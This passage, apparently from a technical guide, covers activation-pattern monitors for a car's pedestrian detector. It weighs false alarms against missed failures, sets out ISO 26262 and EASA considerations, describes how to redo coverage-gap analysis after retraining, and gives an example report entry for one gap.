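| Tolerance | False alarms | Failures caught | Failures missed | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 798 | 18 | 12 | 2% |
| 1 unit | 100 | 9 | 21 | 8% |
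| 2 units | 10 | 3 | 27 | 23% |

The best setting depends on what the car does after an alarm. Suppose it stops hard, and a needless stop has a severity of 1. If a missed failure has a severity of 1,000, the strictest setting causes the least harm, with a total of 12,798 compared with 21,100 and 27,010 for the looser settings. If other sensors catch most of the people whom the detector misses, the average severity of a missed failure might be only 50. The totals are then 1,398, 1,150 and 1,360, so a tolerance of one unit is best. A strict monitor could also make the car so unpleasant to drive that people switch the system off.

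The number of units monitored also matters. Ma and colleagues found that almost every photograph produced its own pattern across a large network, so a monitor that covered every unit and allowed no tolerance would raise an alarm on nearly every frame. The team can estimate the false alarm rate from ordinary drives without labels, because nearly all alarms there will be false. To estimate the share of failures the monitor misses, the team needs a collection of real failures, which is much harder to obtain.

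This monitor would not detect the gap in the detector's outline unit. Activations of 0.8 and 5 both count as "on", so a half-hidden child can produce the same pattern as a fully visible one. Even a monitor that recorded bands of values would not flag the child, because 80 training images fall into the band that the test set missed. The monitor flags patterns missing from training, while the gap list contains regions missing from the tests. To watch a test gap, the team should add a direct rule, such as logging every frame on which the outline unit is between 0.5 and 2.5.

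Developers can also use a monitor as evidence in the safety case. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) argues that a monitor can serve as a safety mechanism under ISO 26262 if it detects the AI component's failures and puts the vehicle into a safe state. The standard requires such mechanisms to have sufficient diagnostic coverage. If diagnostic coverage means the share of failures that the monitor catches, it is 60 percent at the strictest setting in the table. An assessor should not confuse this figure with the share of activation regions that the tests reach.

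### Repeating the analysis after retraining

Retraining changes the weights, so the old regions may become meaningless. If unit 41 responded to upright outlines before retraining, it may respond to shadows afterwards, or several units may share its former role. An entry for "unit 41 between 0.5 and 2.5" then describes a different set of images or none.

The inputs that the team collected for the old gap remain useful. After retraining, the team should:

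1. Run the training and test data again, and list the gaps with the same settings as before.
2. Run the tests from the old gaps, check whether the new network passes them, and note which regions they now reach.
3. Rebuild the monitor from the new training patterns and measure its alarm rate.
4. Estimate the failure rate again with fresh tests.

The first three steps need mostly computing time because the labels are still valid, but the fourth needs new data. EASA warns that changing the data or the training in response to test results may invalidate the test set, in which case the developers need a new, independent one.

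Smaller changes can also alter activations, such as removing weights or storing them with fewer digits. Developers often do this to make a network run faster, and EASA asks them to assess how it affects the network's behaviour. Moving a system to a new place leaves the network unchanged but alters how often each situation occurs. If an airport system moves to another airport, developers should check the domain and the data again under EASA's guidance. Any list of gaps would soon be out of date for a network that keeps learning in operation, and EASA does not accept such networks at this stage.

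### A report entry for one gap

The assessor needs one entry per gap, with enough detail to repeat the analysis. The example below continues the outline-unit case. Suppose the 200,000 unlabelled frames come from about 20,000 encounters in ordinary driving, and the team has now run the detector on the new tests.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Network | Version 3.2, stored with its training data, test set and settings |
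| Definition | Outline unit between 0.5 and 2.5, which none of the 10,000 test images reached |
| Sensitivity to settings | Empty with 5, 10 and 20 sections |
| Reachability | Reachable: 80 of 100,000 training images and 14 recorded encounters |
| Likely cause | Half-hidden people in poor light (9 encounters), posters or dummies (3), unknown (2) |
| Tests added | One frame from each of the 12 explained encounters, and 30 staged scenes, of which 22 reach the gap |
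| Failures | Missed the person in 2 of 9 recorded encounters and 8 of 30 staged scenes; drew a box around 1 of 3 posters or dummies |
| Estimated exposure | 14 of 20,000 encounters, or 0.07 percent (95 percent range: 0.04 to 0.12) |
| Estimated misses | 2 of 20,000 encounters, or 0.01 percent; at most about 0.05 percent if both unexplained encounters are also misses |
| Decision | Open. Record more half-hidden people for training and for a separate test set. Until the new version passes, limit speed beside parked vehicles in poor light and log every frame in the band. |
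| Review | After any retraining, or if more than 0.12 percent of encounters reach the band |

The estimate of misses excludes the staged scenes, which the team deliberately made difficult. The team should label the two unexplained encounters before the assessor decides, because they could double the estimate.
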